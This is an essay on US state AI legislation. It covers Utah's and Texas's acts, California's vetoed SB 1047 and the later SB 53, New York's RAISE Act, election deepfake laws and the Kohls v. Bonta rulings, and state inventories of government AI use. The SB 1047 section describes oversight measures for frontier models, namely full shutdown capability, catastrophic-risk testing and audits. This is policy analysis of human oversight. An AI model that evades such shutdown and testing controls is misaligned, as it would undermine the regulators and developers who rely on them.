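GovTech's article on the Council of State Governments' report gives Utah's and Texas's acts about half a sentence each. It credits Utah's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Policy Act with "the first AI-centered consumer protections". The act is mainly about disclosure. If a customer asks, a business must say that they are talking to a machine, and it can't escape consumer protection law by blaming the AI. Utah's legislators narrowed the disclosure rules in 2025, so descriptions of the original version overstate what businesses must do. Manatt's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High Risk AI* contrasts the Utah act's focus on generative AI in commercial communications with Colorado's risk-based approach.

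According to GovTech, the Texas act, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, makes companies get a person's explicit consent before they use biometric data commercially. This is misleading, because Texas has required consent for commercial uses of biometric identifiers since 2009, and the new act only amends that law. The act's more important provisions bar companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm or crime. The act took effect on January 1, 2026.

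Representative Giovanni Capriglione's first draft in Texas was closer to Colorado's act. Route Fifty reported in December 2024 that a coalition was already attacking it for "burdensome compliance costs". Under the enacted version, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove intent, so software like Amazon's would probably not violate the law unless the company wanted to disadvantage women. The law is therefore cheap to comply with, but it does little about the discrimination that machine learning is most likely to produce.

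### California's SB 1047 and the largest models

Colorado's and Texas's discrimination rules deal with decisions about individuals, while California's Senate Bill 1047 was about catastrophes, such as an attack on the power grid aided by a very capable AI model. A rejected applicant can get an explanation and a second review, but a mass-casualty attack can't be corrected that way, so a law against catastrophes has to work mostly by prevention. Such a law also applies to only a handful of developers, whereas any employer or landlord could be a deployer under Colorado's act.

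GovTech's Industry Insider site covered SB 1047 while it was pending. The Government Technology story quotes the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, as saying the goal was "to get ahead of the risks". It names Google, Meta and the startup accelerator Y Combinator among the opponents. It also suggests that SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed, might be the most consequential of the AI bills then before the states.

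The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered versions that a developer had fine-tuned (trained further) for more than $10 million. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener described the bill as a "light-touch, commonsense measure" that wrote into law what many large companies had already promised to do.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model from theft and tampering, and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer would then have had to test whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from events such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year. An earlier version would also have created a new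 state division to oversee frontier models, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and required operators of large computing clusters to verify their customers' identities.

The bill's liability provisions alarmed the industry most. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), the attorney general could hold developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. In the most serious cases, the penalty for a first violation could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model.

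AI companies were on both sides of the debate over the bill. Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* lists Anthropic and Elon Musk among the supporters, and OpenAI, Meta and Nancy Pelosi among the opponents. Some people who wanted more regulation also disliked the bill. In KQED's *How California Lawmakers AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute said the bill paid too much attention to existential risk and too little to discrimination.

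### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, objecting that it covered models based only on their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security" (quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*). CFO Dive reported that he also criticized the bill for not taking into account whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

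Wiener called the veto a "missed opportunity" that left everyone less safe, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). He had told KQED that the bill was meant to stop large models from making it easier to commit harms that people were already attempting. The blogger Zvi replied to the governor's message line by line in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, arguing that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

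Newsom's point about smaller models is a good one, because a fixed threshold becomes less reliable as developers learn to get more from the same computing power. But if a threshold misses some dangerous models, that is a reason to update it or add other tests, and the veto left the largest models without these rules too. His point about high-risk settings is weaker. Colorado had adopted roughly this test, and it suits software that ranks job applicants, but a model that can help someone build a chemical weapon is dangerous even if the developer sells it as a general-purpose assistant.

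### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In 2025, Wiener introduced Senate Bill 53, which at first dealt mostly with protecting whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). He expanded it after a working group that Newsom had set up recommended more transparency about frontier models. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, helped lead the group. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

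SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but requires much less. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. The law has no shutdown requirement and no mandatory audit. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* gives the threshold for catastrophic risk as 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also says that only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue must comply, which is slightly too narrow because smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about new models.

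Late amendments weakened the bill further. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and exempted companies from publicly disclosing risk assessments of models they use only internally. A $1 million fine is small for a company with $500 million in revenue, so the law probably depends more on embarrassment and on employees willing to report that their company has ignored its own framework.

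New York's RAISE Act also changed before it became law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. New York still gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's.

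California dropped the audits that Wiener's SB 1047 would have required, but other states are taking them up. Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law that requires annual independent audits, according to 葉. The RAISE Act sequel under discussion in New York would also require audits, and StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026) reports that it would give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop their models. Wiener's bill may therefore have been early on audits rather than extreme.

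## Deepfakes, elections and governments' own use of AI

Edinger has no confirmed byline on an article about election deepfakes or AI inventories, so this section has no interviews by her with officials or experts on either subject. GovTech briefly covered election deepfakes in its article on the Council of State Governments' report. According to the article, California's Assembly Bill 502 "prohibits malicious AI-generated media in election communications", while North Dakota's House Bill 1167 requires a disclaimer on political media that uses AI to impersonate someone.

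North Dakota's law dates from August 1, 2025, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*, a table of state statutes. AB 502's enactment is unconfirmed, so "would prohibit" would have been safer wording. GovTech also left out that a federal judge had struck down California's existing restrictions about three months before the article appeared, so a reader could easily conclude that the state still had a working ban.

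### Labels and bans

The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election deepfake laws in June 2026, according to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). Of these, 28 require disclosure, so a deepfake can circulate as long as it carries a warning that AI was involved. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit certain deepfakes with or without a warning.

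The number has nearly doubled in two years. Governing's *Deepfakes Dominate Early Attempts to Regulate AI* (2024) put it at 16 in mid-2024. That May, Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, used a deepfake video to warn about fabricated political content, and the governor signed a labeling law shortly afterward.

Louisiana's June 2026 deepfake law lets a campaign ad use AI to fake a mayoral candidate's confession to bribery if the ad carries a clear warning, though other laws, such as those on defamation, still apply. If the ad has no warning and damages the candidate's reputation or deceives voters, the penalty can reach $2,000 and two years in prison. The law excludes federal races, so it doesn't require a warning on a similar ad about a candidate for Congress.

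Maryland's ban is stricter, but it doesn't cover every election deepfake. The governor signed Senate Bill 141 in May 2026, and it took effect on June 1, according to Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms* (2026). A label is no defense, and a conviction can bring up to five years in prison. However, a prosecutor has to show that the person acted knowingly or recklessly, produced materially false information, and intended something such as influencing a vote. The law also requires actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition, but it doesn't define harm. Misleading voters about the mayoral candidate might therefore not be enough for a conviction.

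These laws have had little visible effect so far. Tech Policy Press' *Regulating Election Deepfakes* compared 18 states' laws and found no apparent prosecutions for manipulated media in the 2024 elections. According to the Kansas Press Association article, the Wesleyan Media Project counted at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI in the 2026 election cycle up to early September, and about seven in ten didn't disclose the use of AI. Many of those ads probably didn't have to, since the count includes uses of AI other than deceptive impersonation.

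### The California rulings

The main free-speech case began on September 17, 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr. Reagan", sued California's attorney general and secretary of state. He challenged two state laws, AB 2655 and AB 2839 (Pollard, 2025, *Kohls v. Bonta*). AB 2655 put duties on large online platforms, while AB 2839 applied to the people who post. The satirical site The Babylon Bee later joined the suit.

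AB 2655 was struck down under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act rather than on free speech grounds. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) holds that AB 2655 violates Section 230, which preempts it. California then agreed not to enforce the law against any provider of an interactive computer service, so the court didn't need to decide the constitutional claims. The ruling shows that an existing federal law can preempt a state law without a new act of Congress. Maryland's legislators seem to have noticed the conflict with Section 230, because their law lets the state's election administrator ask a court to remove misinformation, but not from online services that host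 other people's posts.

A court struck down AB 2839 on First Amendment grounds. The law let people sue users who shared "materially deceptive" AI content about elections, and it required satirists to label such content. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the ban covered the 120 days before an election. The court first blocked the law on October 2, 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*. Judge John A. Mendez (2025) granted the plaintiffs final judgment in *Kohls v. Bonta* the following August.

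Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections. But a state that restricts speech because of its content usually has to use the least restrictive means available, and he found that California hadn't. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) adds that he faulted the law both for censoring speech and for compelling it, in the form of labels on satire. He conceded that deepfakes "arguably pose significant risks to electoral integrity", but wrote that "censorship or legislative fiat" could not solve the problem.

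The point about compelled speech matters most to the 28 states that rely on labels. A warning on a realistic fake confession is much easier to defend than one on a parody, where it spoils the joke and protects few people because most viewers can already tell it's a parody. Label laws that exempt satire are therefore probably safer than AB 2839 was, though a court could still object to a label's size or wording.

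Mendez's decision doesn't bind judges in other states, and there is no confirmed report of a higher court reversing it. Pollard's case page marks the suit as ongoing, but the summary dates from June 2025, before either final ruling, so it doesn't show whether California has appealed. Other states have kept legislating. Vermont's legislature had the ruling on file in January 2026 while it considered its own deepfake bill. In Minnesota, a state representative who had posted deepfakes challenged that state's ban, which was still on the National Conference's list in June 2026. R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) had placed California among the first three states with bans, but the National Conference no longer listed it among the states with bans, presumably because of Mendez's ruling.

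### What supporters reply

Supporters' best argument is that rebuttal, the usual answer to a false claim, can come too late. Public Citizen's *Tracker* points out that someone could release a deepfake hours before an election, when nobody has time to debunk it. This argument is convincing for the last few days of a campaign, but much less so for a 120-day window, in which a candidate has months to respond.

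Many supporters have also stopped asking for bans. *A.I. Deepfakes And Chatbots*, a set of slides for Alaska's legislature, recommends prohibiting only unlabeled deepfakes. R Street suggests that First Amendment concerns are one likely reason most states prefer disclosure. Public Citizen stresses that the laws have had support from both parties in every state that passed one. This is good evidence that the laws are popular, but courts can still strike them down.

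The evidence on labels is mixed. A 2025 study described in the Kansas Press Association article tested warnings on misleading AI images in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. People who saw a warning were less likely to believe the post, but a label that only identified the image as AI-generated barely changed their willingness to share it. Another study found that people rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, so labels can also make people doubt accurate information.

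Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, object to the laws' focus on AI. If a statute defines AI narrowly, a dishonest campaign can tell the same lie with a different tool. If it defines AI broadly, it may cover ordinary photo editing. Maryland's law partly avoids the first problem by including "other digital tools", but it then depends heavily on proof of intent.

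Powers Gardner and Cleland also report that election officials now worry less about fake candidate ads than about fake evidence of fraud. Los Angeles County's registrar found that people had used AI to manipulate public footage of ballot counting during California's June 2026 primary. A law like Louisiana's, written for ads about candidates, would not cover such a video. Maryland is better equipped to respond because its election administrator must publicly correct credibly reported misinformation about voting procedures and results, although the correction may come after people have voted.

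### How an AI inventory works

Edinger's confirmed work comes a little closer to governments' own use of AI. In her 2024 accessibility article, Ashley Bloom of Massachusetts explained why an accessibility officer needs influence at the executive level, and state AI officers now have much the same need. The notes to the Government Technology podcast she joined that year describe governments taking AI "beyond pilot projects into everyday operations". An agency can't check those systems for errors or discrimination until it knows which ones it has, and an AI inventory is supposed to list them.

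Federal agencies have had to keep inventories of their AI uses since President Trump signed an executive order in his first term. By October 2025, at least 13 states and two cities had requirements of their own, according to *Best Practices for Public Sector AI Use Case Inventories* (2025). Connecticut was one of the early states, and its 2023 law is a fairly clear example of the whole process.

The process starts with a definition, because an agency reports only what the definition covers. The definition in Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 23-16* (2023) includes systems that learn from experience, systems designed to think or act like a human, and any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". This is broad enough to include much ordinary software, and an agency would struggle to argue that its fraud-detection program fell outside it.

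In Connecticut, the Department of Administrative Services must collect this information every year. Mississippi has a good procedure for doing so. According to the Mississippi Department of Information Technology Services' *2025 AI Inventory Report* (2025), the state sent every agency a standard spreadsheet in April 2025. An agency with no AI in use or under consideration had to return a letter from its head confirming this. After the June deadline, staff listed the agencies that hadn't replied. Requiring the letter is sensible because it distinguishes agencies that use no AI from those that ignored the request.

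Connecticut's act requires inventories of AI systems to list each system's name, vendor and general uses, whether it makes or informs decisions, and whether it had an impact assessment before the agency started using it. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence, Automated Decision-Making and Personal Data Privacy* (2023), both the executive and judicial branches must post their inventories online. The State of Connecticut's *Executive Branch Artificial Intelligence System Inventory* was still current in December 2025, when the state last modified its catalog entry.

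Agencies also have to carry out impact assessments, as deployers would have had to under Colorado's 2024 act. Connecticut's act requires agencies to assess a system for unlawful discrimination before they introduce it, and Orrick notes that the Department of Administrative Services must keep assessing systems in use. Route Fifty's *Governor Paves the Way for an 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2023) reported that the courts also had to write policies to prevent discrimination. Senate Bill 5 has since amended the Connecticut law.

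The last step is to act on the findings by fixing a system, limiting its use or switching it off. Laws tend to be vaguest about this step. Under Biden-era federal guidance, which NCSL summarizes, agencies were supposed to make contingency plans and keep monitoring their systems for new risks, but an agency needs staff to do that monitoring.

Maryland and Texas put more weight on the later steps. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) recommended Maryland's SB 818 (2024) as a model for other states because it combines impact assessments with strong reporting rules. GovTech describes Texas's SB 1964 (2025) as a structure for transparent government use of AI. The act gives special attention to "heightened scrutiny" systems, which are meant to make a consequential decision or be a controlling factor in one. Agencies therefore don't have to write long reports on translation software, but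 they have a reason to describe a program as merely advisory. SB 1964 is easy to confuse with the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which contains the ban on social scoring.

### What New York's inventory left out

New York published its first inventory of state agencies' AI use on December 30, 2025. New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) found that only 13 of roughly 100 state agencies had reported anything, listing 19 programs between them. The entries range from Google Translate, which the Department of State uses on forms, to companion robots that the Office for the Aging gives to lonely older people.

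The short list has serious omissions. The Department of Motor Vehicles reported two tools but not the facial recognition it has used against fraud since 2010. The State Police aren't listed, although state contract records show that they use Dataminr, an AI threat monitor that the state's homeland security department also uses and did report. Chatbots at seven county social services departments are missing too.

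The definition explains some of this, because New York counts only systems that "directly impact the public" and leaves out "back-office" tools. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists told New York Focus that a program for prioritizing grant applications or triaging child welfare cases may look internal but could reasonably count as affecting the public. Two agencies could read the rule in good faith and report different things. But the definition can't explain why facial recognition is missing, since the software clearly affects drivers it wrongly flags for fraud.

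Nobody checked the entries independently, either. The state comptroller had warned in April 2025 that training was "non-existent" and that the inventory would miss some uses. Dru Rai, director of the state's Office of Information Technology Services, told a budget hearing that the list was probably "smaller than it should be". He guessed that agencies had withheld some tools for safety or privacy reasons, which the rules allow. CDT had recommended New York's law along with Maryland's, so even a well-regarded law does not guarantee a good inventory.

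Even a complete entry may not lead to action. The Labor Department listed Eightfold, a hiring platform facing a lawsuit over its screening practices. When State Senator Kristen Gonzalez asked Rai how his office was managing such risks, he said of the agencies that "they are responsible for taking the risk". In June 2026, his office removed a provision that would have required certain agencies, including the Labor Department, to assess their risks jointly with the office.

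California reported that no state agency used AI in a high-risk way in 2025, despite public controversies over several programs. The Federation of American Scientists treats California as a cautionary case and argues that inventories need technical staff inside government. This seems right, because a procurement officer who has never examined a benefits program may not know that it uses machine learning.

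### The people who have to compile them

Inventories matter more to GovTech's readers than most AI laws do because the readers have to compile the inventories themselves. A chief information officer has to decide whether an old fraud filter counts as AI, get answers from contractors, and explain the gaps to legislators, as Rai had to. Other states' inventories can help. GovTech's tracker points readers to Connecticut's, which lists each agency's tools, what they are used to decide, and who sells them, so an official elsewhere can see what a similar agency bought and ask how well it works.

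NASCIO's November 2026 survey of AI officers in 33 states and territories suggests that many of these officials have limited means to act on what they find. Fox-Sowell reports that 97 percent of respondents had AI policies or guidance and 83 percent had a process for reviewing agencies' proposed uses. But only 44 percent could set statewide AI policy on their own, and just over half could enforce it. Fifty-six percent said their states had no dedicated AI budget, and 75 percent named too few staff as one of their biggest challenges.

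At least 46 states have someone in charge of AI, and 76 percent of survey respondents were the first to hold their position in its current form. State chief information officers created most of these positions by directive, without a statute or an executive order, so their successors could presumably abolish them just as easily. An AI officer appointed this way can ask the state police for a list of their AI systems but may have no way to compel them to provide it.
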